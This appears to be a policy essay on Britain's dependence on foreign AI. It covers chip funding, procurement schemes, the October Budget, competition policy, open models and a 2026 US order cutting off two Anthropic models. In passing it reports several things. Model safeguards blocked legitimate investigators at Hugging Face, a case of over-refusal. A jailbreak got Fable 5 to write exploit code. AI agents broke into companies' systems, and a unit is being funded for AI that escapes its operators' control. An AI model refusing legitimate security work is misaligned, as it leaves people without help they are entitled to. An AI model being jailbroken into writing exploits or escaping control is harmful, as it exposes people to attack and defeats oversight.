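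The supercomputer will combine several kinds of chip, because chips designed for one task can do it faster or with less power than general-purpose ones. Researchers, start-ups and public services will use it. The government hopes British designs will form a "crucial part" of it, but hasn't reserved it for them. The supercomputer will arrive after the next general election, which is a good reason for concern given what happened to the Edinburgh machine.

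The venture fund shows how willing ministers are to work with foreign companies. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, will run it and open its first office outside the United States in Britain. The Business Bank has never invested more in a single fund. British chip designers need investors who understand chips, and ministers evidently think Playground does, though a strict believer in British ownership would object to a foreign manager.

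Chips are a sensible place to look for leverage. Britain already has Arm and several promising start-ups, and the market is moving towards specialised designs, where a newcomer has a better chance than it would against Nvidia's general-purpose chips. But according to the plan itself, the most advanced manufacturing is concentrated in a few places abroad. British-designed chips will therefore be made in foreign factories, which would give others leverage over Britain even as Britain gained leverage over its customers.

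### How an advance commitment differs from a grant

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a specification agreed beforehand. Unlike a grant, which funds the attempt, it pays only if the company succeeds.

A hypothetical start-up needs £30m to develop a chip and has an even chance of success. If the government gives it a £30m grant and the chip fails, the taxpayer loses £30m. The government could instead promise to buy £100m worth of the chips if they meet the specification. If those chips would cost £20m to make, investors see an even chance of earning £80m, or £40m on average, so they put up the £30m themselves. If the chip fails, they lose their money and the government pays nothing. If it works, the government pays £100m for chips for its supercomputer.

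The government also doesn't have to guess which company has the best idea, because it can wait to see whose chip works. But the commitment doesn't help start-ups that are unlikely to succeed. If the start-up's chance of success were three in ten, the commitment would be worth £24m to investors, and they would not invest their £30m. Companies at that stage need grants, so it makes sense for the plan to also include £120m for early research and testing.

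The specification is difficult to set because the government wants hardware that outperforms the current state of the art, and Nvidia and its rivals keep improving their chips. If officials set the target too low, they may have to buy chips that are out of date by the time the supercomputer opens in 2030. If they set it too high, investors will doubt that anyone can reach it and the promise will attract no money.

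This commitment is meant to prove that a new design works, whereas the procurement guarantee the signatories want would pay for large amounts of ordinary computing. A successful company gets a first customer it can name to others. The commitment does very little for a bank or ministry worried about losing its current AI supplier.

### The competition for public services

On 31 August the government opened the first contests in a £100m scheme to buy AI from British start-ups. The contests cover four problems: productivity in the NHS, the efficiency of AI computing, connecting data and AI systems across defence, and testing the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Departments will work with the winners on demonstrators (versions good enough to test in real conditions).

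Small companies often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover or cash reserves that officials ask for, so the scheme can pay them in advance. Winners also keep the intellectual property, which makes it easier for them to raise money and sell elsewhere but leaves the state with no claim on the technology if a foreign company buys them. Ministers could have asked for a permanent right to use whatever they had paid to develop. This would have protected the departments with little harm to the start-ups.

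A successful demonstrator also does not automatically become a national service. After an NHS trial, a hospital still needs a budget and a contract before it can use the product every day. The scheme makes the state a customer, which is closer to what the signatories asked for than the fund is, but it pays only for the trial and leaves the larger purchase for later.

The government's schemes give start-ups capital, computing power and a first customer, but none would keep a hospital's or a bank's AI running next year if an American supplier withdrew. Cosine's Lumen Sovereign, a British model trained on free public compute, may come closest, but hospitals and banks would still need machines to run it on. The government could reply that successful companies will eventually provide this backup. Perhaps they will, but a growth policy takes years to produce it, and in the meantime a foreign government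 can withdraw access in a day.

### The October Budget

Healey had an opportunity to change course on 28 October, a month after the letter. In his speech he singled out AI as the clearest case for an active state, and promised a policy based on security and sovereignty. His Budget contained more than £700m for AI, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. Most of it went on security:

- £165m for biosecurity, including £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
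- £120m for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government;
- £70m for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
- £60m for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences;
- £40m for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their operators' control;
- £24m for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities.

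This adds up to £479m, about two thirds of the package. The spending is worthwhile, especially after AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer. Better cyber defences protect Britain from attackers, but they don't address the signatories' fear of losing a supplier.

Three smaller items are closer to their concerns. The fund gets another £60m and a new focus on physical and industrial AI, such as robotics. The procurement competitions get £60m and a new chip design academy gets £18m, Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. The three total £138m, about a fifth of the package and about 0.7% of the £20bn requested in the letter.

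The government presented the package partly as a way to reduce dependence. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, said it "cuts UK dependence on other countries". Narayan added that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200m of support from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the government's contribution and mainly in credits for using their models. Healey's officials called this a vote of confidence in Britain. The offer is generous and ministers were probably right to accept it, but a laboratory that relies on those credits will stop some of its work if either company has to withdraw its models.

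The government was short of money. Conflict in the Middle East had raised government borrowing costs around the world, and HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) put debt interest an average of £14bn a year higher than in the spring forecast. That increase is three and a half times the average annual cost of the letter's programme, £4bn.

The government's fiscal rules left room for a large part of the programme. One rule requires debt, minus financial assets such as shares and loans, to fall as a share of national income, and the Treasury expected to meet it with £24bn to spare in 2029-30. Borrowing £4bn more that year to build data centres would use about a sixth of that margin. Buying shares in data centre companies would use less, because the rule counts shares as assets. Contracts to buy computing would mostly fall under a separate rule on day-to-day spending, where the margin was £15bn.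 But other departments wanted to use the same margins, and Healey had promised to rebuild them.

### The letter's demands and what has happened to them

Ministers haven't formally refused any of the letter's demands. Any public reply has attracted little notice, so their actions are the main evidence of their views. The table gives the position in early December 2026. Several of the measures predate the letter.

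| What the letter asked for | Position | What the government has done |
|---|---|---|
| Treat AI as strategic national infrastructure | Partly granted | Data centres have counted as critical national infrastructure since 2024 |
| A five-year programme worth at least £20bn | Not granted | More than £700m for AI in the Budget, about £138m of it for British AI companies and chip design |
| A Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days | Unanswered | The 90 days end on 27 December |
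| A cross-party strategy lasting ten years | Unanswered | The government is preparing its own 10 Year Plan, which covers the whole country's future |
| Changes to planning, energy and long-term contracts | Partly granted | A Data Centre Covenant offers extra help to strategic data centres that pass certain tests |
| A fast-track procurement route for urgent priorities | Partly granted | The competition, which opened before the letter, pays start-ups early but only for demonstrators |
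| Money for British models | Partly granted | Investment and free compute from the Sovereign AI Fund, with £60m more in the Budget |
| No reliance on a single model or stack in critical infrastructure | Unanswered | The reported Budget measures include no such rule |

The Capability Plan and the rule against relying on one model would cost the Treasury little, but both would be politically difficult for ministers. A plan would have to list the services that need protection, and anyone could then compare that list with the spending. The rule would raise costs for companies that run critical infrastructure, and ministers may not want that in a year when they are promising to cut business costs.

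Technology executives didn't regard the October package as a comprehensive strategy. Two days after the Treasury announced most of it, they were still warning Healey that without one, Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign companies, according to Koopman (2026), in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*. Reactions to the Budget itself were mixed. Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI monitors AI systems, welcomed the money for security but wanted clearer guidance for businesses, according to Callegari (2026), in *Autumn Budget 2026*.

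### Repeated announcements and small sums

Critics complain that the government keeps announcing the same money, and the record largely supports them. The fund's £500m appeared in the June 2025 spending review, as Pinsent Masons reported. It appeared again in March 2026 in the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, and Kendall launched the fund in April. The June hardware plan then listed the fund among its forms of support, but did not add the £500m to the total.

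TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* (2025) traced the advance commitment to an announcement on 20 November 2025, when it was worth £100m. In June 2026 the government raised it to £150m and included it in the £400m for chips, which was part of the £750m for the supercomputer, which was in turn part of the £1.1bn plan. Starmer announced the £400m on the morning of 8 June, and Kendall announced the full plan later that day. The original £100m was therefore included in five different totals.

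The £80m for skills also included £35m of old money. Subtracting that and the original £100m leaves at most about £980m of new money in the £1.1bn plan.

The government can reasonably answer part of this complaint. A spending review sets money aside, a launch gives it to people who can spend it, and a contract pays it out, so ministers can fairly announce each step. The fund did start investing, and the advance commitment did grow by half. But the headlines rarely separate new money from old, so the public can't easily tell how much the effort is growing.

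The complaint that the sums are too small is more serious. The enlarged fund, the hardware plan, the £100m competition and the chip academy come to about £1.8bn, or £1.7bn if the competition's money comes out of the fund. The Edinburgh supercomputer would raise the total to about £2.5bn. The chip start-up Fractile raised £165m from investors in May 2026, which is a third of the fund's original budget and more than the whole advance commitment. A fund of that size can help a company get started but can't meet its funding needs once it succeeds. Kendall replies that the British Business Bank takes over at that point, and the 2025 spending review did give the bank almost £3bn more, though for companies of every kind.

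Ministers can also point to the £28bn of confirmed private investment that the hardware plan counts in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps data centres with planning and grid connections. If private investment counted towards the letter's £20bn, as it might under co-investment, the government could argue that it had already delivered more than the signatories asked for. The signatories would reply that much of this money comes from foreign companies building for their own customers, and that the letter asked for infrastructure under British control. They are right, but they haven't said how much of the £28bn they would exclude for that reason.

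Speed is a separate problem. One founder, commenting under Kendall's article, said they had spent two years trying to show a British AI system to the government and ended up with a letter wishing the company success. One disappointed applicant's complaint proves little. But the fund's managers had over 200 requests for computing in three months and can't back everybody, so many other founders must have had a similar letter or be waiting for one.

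Any much larger commitment would now have to come in the 10 Year Plan or the next spending review, because the Budget document defers the government's longer-term decisions to them.

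## The case for a strategy first, competition, open models or alliances

Many people who worry about Britain's dependence on foreign AI would begin with a national strategy, tougher competition policy, models that anyone can download, or capacity shared with allies, rather than a £20bn programme. Most of them published their proposals before the September letter, so readers have to infer what they would think of its demands.

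### Deciding what to protect before paying for it

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, sent Narayan its advice in July 2026. The advice became public on 19 October, nine days before the Budget. According to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, the council wants ministers to work out "where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable" and where Britain has a credible chance to lead. It made four recommendations:

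- map the country's AI infrastructure;
- appoint one official to coordinate investment decisions;
- strengthen skills, research and access to data;
- test British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, while keeping access to the leading foreign ones.

A map of this kind would probably show that many services need no backup. If a hospital loses an AI tool that drafts letters to patients, staff can write them for a few weeks, but a bank that loses its fraud checks may have to stop payments within hours. The letter's signatories also want a plan, but they asked for £20bn before anyone had listed the services to protect.

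Waiting for the plan also has a cost. Suppose Britain's expected loss from cut-offs is £1bn a year and the programme would prevent all of it. Six months of planning would then cost £500m, or 2.5% of the £20bn, and would be worthwhile if the plan raised the value of the spending by more than that. Three years of planning would cost £3bn, which would be much harder to justify.

Three years is a plausible figure. The science and technology committee complained in July that the government had no framework for technology partnerships, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026), and ministers have not produced a strategy despite several other requests. The new government also abolished the technology department that month. Ten days later it still couldn't say who was in charge of data policy, according to informationmatters' *The Digital Sovereignty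 Brief #7*. The council's request for a single responsible official therefore looks sensible, though an official without a budget can only coordinate what others fund.

EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that the council defines sovereignty as enough influence over AI for Britain to meet its own goals, gain economic and public value, and remain resilient under pressure. This definition won't settle much either, because "enough" has the same problem as in Narayan's definition.

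The proposed trials are more useful because they would show whether British models are good enough before the government commits to buying them at scale. The council suggested reserving time on national supercomputers for the trials, and considering an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. But start-ups have already requested far more supercomputer time than is available, so each trial would displace other work.

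UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, asked Healey for substantial funding for a national strategy, and its members would expect to win some of the work. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the government's existing schemes but said that "nothing joins them together", Koopman reported just before the Budget. Because UKAI wants substantial funding as well as a strategy, its position is the closest to the signatories' of all the groups in this section.

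UKAI's main evidence was a recent Google Cloud outage that affected banks, businesses and courts. The outage is a good argument for having a second supplier, but it doesn't show that either supplier should be British, because a British cloud company can have outages too. Charlotte Wilson of the Israeli security company Check Point, whom Woollacott quotes, argued that the strategy belongs in the defence budget. This makes some sense, since the armed forces already pay for equipment they hope never to use, but the standby machines would then have to compete with ships and ammunition for funding.

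### How public purchasing can deepen dependence

*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, argues that the government has concentrated too much on supplying technology and too little on what the public sector buys. In its account, a department trying to save money buys an AI service from an established company, usually an American one. Without a large customer at home, British companies struggle to get the revenue and practical experience they need to grow. Some sell up or move abroad, which leaves the next department with even fewer British products to choose from. Meanwhile, another part of the government is paying to develop British AI that no department has promised to use.

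One of ai@cam's examples is Tract, an AI company that closed after two years. Its founders called the British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change" for the growth their investors expected. Founders of failed companies often blame the market, so this is weak evidence on its own. But the mechanism is plausible, because a supplier has an advantage when the contract is renewed if staff have already learned its system and connected other systems to it.

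ai@cam also argues that a country can't "bank" AI capabilities for later, because they improve through use. This is awkward for anybody who wants a British model mainly as a standby. If no one uses the model in normal years, its developers won't find out where it fails, and hospital staff will meet it for the first time during an emergency.

Cambridge proposes that officials consider, with each purchase, whether the money builds British capability or reinforces dependence. The government would become an anchor customer, as the signatories also want. Its agreements with foreign AI companies, which are now non-binding and mostly provide access, would require the companies to share knowledge and develop products jointly. Somebody in government would be responsible for finding dependence in systems already in use. According to ai@cam, there is currently no clear process for finding out which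 public services would stop without a foreign model.

Suppose a hospital can buy an American tool for £1m or a British one for £1.2m, and the British tool sends its text to an American model. If the hospital bought British, it would pay 20% more, some of the money would still go to America, and a US export order would stop either tool. An official who looked only at the seller's nationality would choose badly. They would also need to know which companies provide each layer of a tool, which suppliers don't always want to reveal.

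Trade law is another obstacle. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement requires Britain to treat suppliers from other members, including the United States, equally in many larger contracts, with exceptions for national security. A general preference for British AI or a fast-track route reserved for British firms would be hard to defend under these rules. A requirement that a service keep running if its foreign supplier withdraws would be easier to defend, because a company of any nationality can try to meet it.

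Although ai@cam is sceptical about spending, it supports part of the signatories' diagnosis. At a workshop in July 2025, participants from universities, industry, civil society and government placed compute, model development and energy among the areas where Britain was weak and sovereignty was at stake. They thought Britain was strong in research, talent, data and chip design. ai@cam recommends building on these strengths, because training an advanced model now costs more than £1bn and Britain has the highest energy costs in Europe for this work. That is good advice on where Britain can compete, but being strong in research would not give a hospital a replacement if it lost access to a model it used.

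### Curbing the power of the largest firms

In July, the free-expression group Article 19 and 15 other organisations wrote to Burnham asking for "an anti-monopoly" response to the big American technology companies. They think these firms' market power suppresses British innovation and leaves the NHS and defence dependent on foreign owners. They want the government to adopt a Tech Sovereignty Strategy, put British and open alternatives into public contracts as standard, and cancel the American company Palantir's contract for the NHS's main data platform. They also want it to encourage the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to use its powers.

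The CMA has two main tools. In a market investigation, it can study a whole market and impose remedies. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can give a company "strategic market status" if the company has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The status doesn't prohibit anything by itself, but it lets the CMA write rules for that company, such as requiring it to let customers move their data to a rival free of charge, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

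So far, the CMA has used these powers cautiously on cloud computing. It began a market investigation in October 2023 and finished in July 2025. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* put the combined share of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) at up to 70% of British customers' spending, in a market worth £10.5bn. Article 19 and its allies put the share at more than three quarters. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering strategic market status for both companies' cloud businesses.

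The CMA's board decided on 31 March 2026 not to pursue this for now. It instead accepted non-binding commitments from the two companies on compatibility with other clouds and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* records that the chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon in Britain, had stood aside from the discussion. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations*, called the decision a surprise and expected it to raise questions about whether the CMA was under-using its new powers.

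There is a reasonable case for this restraint. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* points out that no single company has a monopoly in cloud computing, since Google, IBM, Oracle and others also compete. Voluntary commitments can also take effect sooner than rules that a company fights in court. However, the CMA has since published an October update in *Business software and cloud services* (2026), which describes the steps AWS and Microsoft have taken and concludes that further action by them could improve customers' choice. The CMA can't use its new powers to order that action unless the companies have strategic market status, which rather supports the campaigners.

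The CMA has gone further with Microsoft's business software. It opened an investigation in May and proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in its *Proposed decision* (2026) of 16 October. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products, and the status could lead to rules on bundles and compatibility, according to Salvador's *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (2026). The investigation also matters for the cloud, because Microsoft's licences can make its software more expensive to run on a rival's machines. The CMA has listed cloud licensing and AI features for possible further work, and its final decision is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

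Egress fees are probably a small part of what keeps customers with their cloud provider, though they get most of the attention. If a ministry moved 500 terabytes of data to another cloud at a fee of 5p a gigabyte, it would pay £25,000. Having ten engineers spend six months rebuilding its systems, at £100,000 a year each, would cost another £500,000. The fees matter more to a customer that uses two clouds at once and moves data between them every day. The CMA now seems to be examining the work that switching involves. In November it asked developers how they use identity and access management, the tools that control who may use which system, and Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines. A ministry that has set up thousands of permissions in one company's tools has to recreate them when it leaves.

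Cheaper switching would help British cloud companies compete and would cost the Treasury very little. But a customer who leaves Microsoft may well go to Google, and would still be exposed to an American export order. The CMA can regulate companies but not the US government. Tougher action against American firms, such as a competition ruling against Microsoft, could also provoke Washington. Chatham House notes that Britain's ban on social media for under-16s drew a warning from the US Embassy.

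The campaigners also disagree with the signatories about data centres. They want binding conditions, including renewable power around the clock and a ban on using on-site gas generators to meet demand, while the signatories want planning and energy policy to help AI firms build. The conditions may be justified on environmental grounds, but they would apply to British-owned data centres as well as American ones, so they would make sovereign compute slower and more expensive to build.

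### Downloadable models and the ability to leave

A government that fears losing access to a model can download an open-weight model and keep the copy, although the best open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, needed this kind of backup in July, after AI agents broke into its systems. When its engineers tried to analyse the attack with American models, the models' safety systems couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The engineers switched to a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, as informationmatters reports. Critical services could likewise lose access when they most need it because of a supplier's own rules, without any government order.

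For a ministry, having the file would not be enough. It would need to prepare in roughly this order:

1. Keep its instructions, records and data in formats that other systems can read.
2. Collect a few thousand typical tasks with known good answers.
3. Run an open model on those tasks every few months and fix what it gets wrong.
4. Arrange for machines that can run the model at full volume.
5. Switch over for a day each year, to find out what breaks.

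Contracts can make the first few steps much easier. The ministry could insist on the right to export its data in an open format, a notice period before the supplier changes or removes a model, and paid help with moving. The notice period would not help against an export order that takes effect immediately, and a supplier under such an order may not be able to help with the move. The ministry therefore needs to copy its data before any such order.

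Stanford researchers Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They found that many products sold as sovereign change the form of dependence on the big technology companies without ending it, and that smaller companies mostly build theirs on foreign technology. They recommend open-source AI as one way for governments to have more choice without losing access to the most advanced systems.

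The fourth of the five steps is the hardest. Suppose 50 British organisations each need 200 chips to run their backup models, and each plans to rent them when a cut-off comes. Together they would need 10,000 chips on the same day, nearly twice as many as Isambard-AI has. The country as a whole therefore can't rely on renting, even though a single bank sensibly could. Open models remove much of the letter's case for training British models, but little of its case for British compute.

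Open-weight models have other drawbacks. A developer can stop releasing its models, and the last free version would gradually fall behind. Many good open-weight models are Chinese, and it is difficult to prove that a model has no hidden flaws, even with access to its weights. A bank might accept that risk for a backup that drafts emails, but a defence ministry probably wouldn't for one that handles intelligence. The Turing Institute's proposed model would help if it were good enough.

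### Building capacity with allies

Chatham House wants Britain to be "the best of the rest" behind the United States and China. In its view, AI itself will become cheap, and a country's benefits will be limited by its ability to turn AI into output through energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories. It therefore wants the government to find and clear the blockages in the economy, beginning with life sciences, advanced manufacturing and clean energy. It also wants safe ways to use NHS data in AI development. Few countries have comparable data, so this could give Britain something to bargain with.

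Chatham House proposes having enough computing capacity in Britain to run existing AI models for the most critical services. Any spare capacity would go to start-ups, universities and a shared project with other middle powers. This target is smaller and better defined than the signatories' programme, although Chatham House doesn't say how many chips it would take.

The allies would share the rest. Chatham House suggests common standards for cloud services within NATO, so that members can buy together and avoid being stuck with one company. It also wants the Sovereign AI Fund to back open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth, who could build things that no single country could afford. Other governments have already copied and adapted the code of the British government's website, gov.uk, though website code is much easier to share than scarce chips.

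Countries can save money by sharing the cost of a model, but they may not save any by sharing standby machines. If a model costs £1bn to train, five countries can pay £200m each and all get a full copy. If each of the five needs 10,000 chips in an emergency, a shared reserve of 10,000 might be enough as long as emergencies strike one country at a time. But an American order against foreigners in general, like the one in June, would affect all five at once, and they would need 50,000. Britain should therefore look for partners to build models and software, but it would need to supply most of its emergency machines itself.

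A partner can also let Britain down. ai@cam recalls that countries restricted exports early in the Covid pandemic, and that Britain gained some resilience from having a vaccine maker, AstraZeneca, at home. Allies under pressure will serve their own hospitals first. A treaty could set out each member's share in advance, but the country hosting the machines would still be able to turn them off.

The Chatham House argument also depends on American models remaining available, which the article itself gives reasons to doubt. If Britain makes it easier for factories to use cheap AI, and they build their production around it, losing access to those models would do more damage than before. The article's modest demand for critical inference is therefore more important to its argument than the space it gets suggests.

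### The objection to spending at all

Free-market economists argue against subsidising chosen industries because officials rarely know which technology will succeed and don't lose their own money when they are wrong. Much of their case applies to the £20bn. Britain has already tried to create a national computer champion. In 1968 the government helped to merge several companies into International Computers Limited (ICL), took a stake in it and favoured it when departments bought large computers. ICL had the kind of guaranteed customer the signatories want, but it still needed £200m of government loan guarantees in 1981, and the Japanese company Fujitsu took control of it in 1990.

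The political incentives are also bad. If the whole £20bn were public money, it would cost about £700 per household over five years. Few households will campaign against a cost of £140 a year, but a company that might win a £500m contract has a strong reason to campaign for the programme. The programme would also need engineers and grid connections that are already scarce. If it delayed other projects, some of the new capacity would replace what private investors would have built.

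British firms can also benefit from foreign spending. American investors are paying for enormous data centres, and some of those investors will probably lose money. While they compete for customers, British firms can rent the computing capacity without taking the risk. On this view, the government would be spending taxpayers' money to copy what foreign shareholders are already paying for.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, makes a milder version of the cost argument. Its paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* describes full self-sufficiency as "too expensive, too slow" and impossible for most countries. The signatories aren't asking for full self-sufficiency either. The institute recommends that governments keep real options and choose where to build strength, so it doesn't oppose spending on free-market grounds. It also has an interest of its own,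 because it has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a founder of the American cloud company Oracle.

The free-market case is strongest against subsidies for British models and weakest on emergencies. If a foreign export order cuts off an AI service, a British bank can't restore it by paying more, and the bank has too little reason to prepare if others would bear most of the loss. A free-marketeer could reply that resilience rules for banks would deal with this without the government choosing which companies to back. Such rules are better than a subsidy when the customer is a profitable company, but ministries, hospitals and the armed forces would still have to decide for themselves how much protection to buy.

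### What each alternative keeps from the letter

| Alternative | Demands it supports | Demands it opposes or would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy first | The Capability Plan; British models, after trials | A £20bn commitment before the plan exists (though UKAI also wants substantial funding) |
| Changing what the public sector buys | Procurement reform; the state as first customer | Investment in supply without a promise to use the results |
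| Competition | Procurement reform; no reliance on a single stack | Easier planning and energy rules for data centres |
| Open models and portability | No reliance on a single model; compute for emergencies | Most of the money for training British models |
| Alliances | Compute in Britain for critical services; energy and grid reform | A large programme that Britain runs alone |
| No programme | Faster planning and grid connections | The £20bn, purchase guarantees and money for British models |

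Most of these remedies could go ahead together, and the government could begin several without waiting for a spending review. But ai@cam, Article 19 and Chatham House don't cost their proposals, and the signatories don't explain their £20bn figure. A reserve of machines for critical services might cost a small fraction of £20bn or a large part of it, depending on how many services qualify and how long they must run without American help.

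## How likely Britain is to lose access to foreign AI

Standby machines are worth paying for only if Britain is likely to need them, so the case for the £20bn depends on how often and for how long foreign AI might become unavailable. For the most capable models, there was little evidence about this until the cut-off in June 2026, which both the signatories and their critics have reason to cite.

### The June 2026 cut-off

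Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 refused fewer, and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

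Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21pm Washington time (10:21pm in Britain) on Friday 12 June. Citing national security, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

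Export controls normally require companies to get a licence before they send sensitive goods, such as advanced chips, abroad. The US order on Anthropic's models was by several accounts the first export control aimed at particular AI models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that export experts told Reuters the legal basis was doubtful, because a foreign customer who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it.

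The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The letter gave no detailed explanation of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write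 the exploit. If Anthropic's results are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from other models.

Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of its own safeguards, though. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, called its response bewildering and stressed that the warning came from a partner both sides trusted, according to Asianet Newsable. The Social Cyber Institute notes that the press also reported another explanation, that Anthropic had given a China-linked South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos without the administration's approval. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The US government never published its reasons, so British officials can't know what would trigger another order.

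Downing Street spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain from the restriction. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of this. Administration officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restriction for everyone than for one country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

The US government eventually lifted the restriction for everybody, but Americans regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). After weeks of negotiation, the European Union had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early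 June, but lost it within days.

The department removed the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, but Anthropic was still negotiating over foreign organisations' access to Mythos 5. In a letter seen by Reuters, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

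SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Fable 5 returned with nationality checks. Anthropic's account mentions no such checks, only a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Whether the checks exist matters because a company that could tell Britons from Americans could obey a similar order without inconveniencing its American customers, and the US government would then face much less pressure at home to back down.

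### Few documented effects in Britain

Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few organisations had come to rely on it. Key (2026) called the disruption minimal in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools built on Fable 5, but it named none of them and cited no source. It is unlikely that many hospitals had put the model into use within three days.

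The documented cases are small. *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project* (Cheong and Applegate) reports that a British founder lost access in the middle of a project. *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reports that other business owners complained online, and that one concluded founders shouldn't rely too heavily on AI. The clearest complaint came from outside Britain. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. No British public body appears to have reported a service failure.

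Some failures may have gone unreported because nobody noticed them at first. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software monitoring company APIContext, told SC Magazine UK about a conversation with a senior manager at a large cloud provider concerning customers whose automated systems always used Anthropic's latest model. Those systems switched to the new model when it came out and stopped working, without any alarm, when it disappeared. This evidence is second-hand, but the mechanism is credible. A cheap remedy is to have the program try a second model whenever the first fails to respond, so no customer needed a British data centre to keep its systems running in June.

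### Losing the newest model and losing all of them

The signatories can fairly say the cut-off proved that a foreign government could withdraw a frontier model overnight. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, the University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say the usual plans for a failed supplier don't fit such a case, because the company is still in business and its machines still work, but it can't legally restore access. Customers usually have no claim under their contracts either.

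But British users lost only the newest models, and went back to those they had been using the week before. To use invented figures, if Fable 5 saves a programmer ten hours of work a week and Opus 4.8 saves nine, losing Fable 5 for nineteen days would mean less than three extra hours of work. Losing every AI model for the same period would mean about 27. An order against all American models would mean something in between, depending on how good the remaining models were.

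Cyber security is the main exception, because a defender's model has to keep up with the attackers' models. In July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in browser software. The strongest closed models were able to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of break-in, on about twenty of the flaws, while Kimi K3 couldn't do so on any. A bank that had to rely on Kimi K3 would have missed attacks that a better model could have revealed. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report the results, also say that much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding what to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model.

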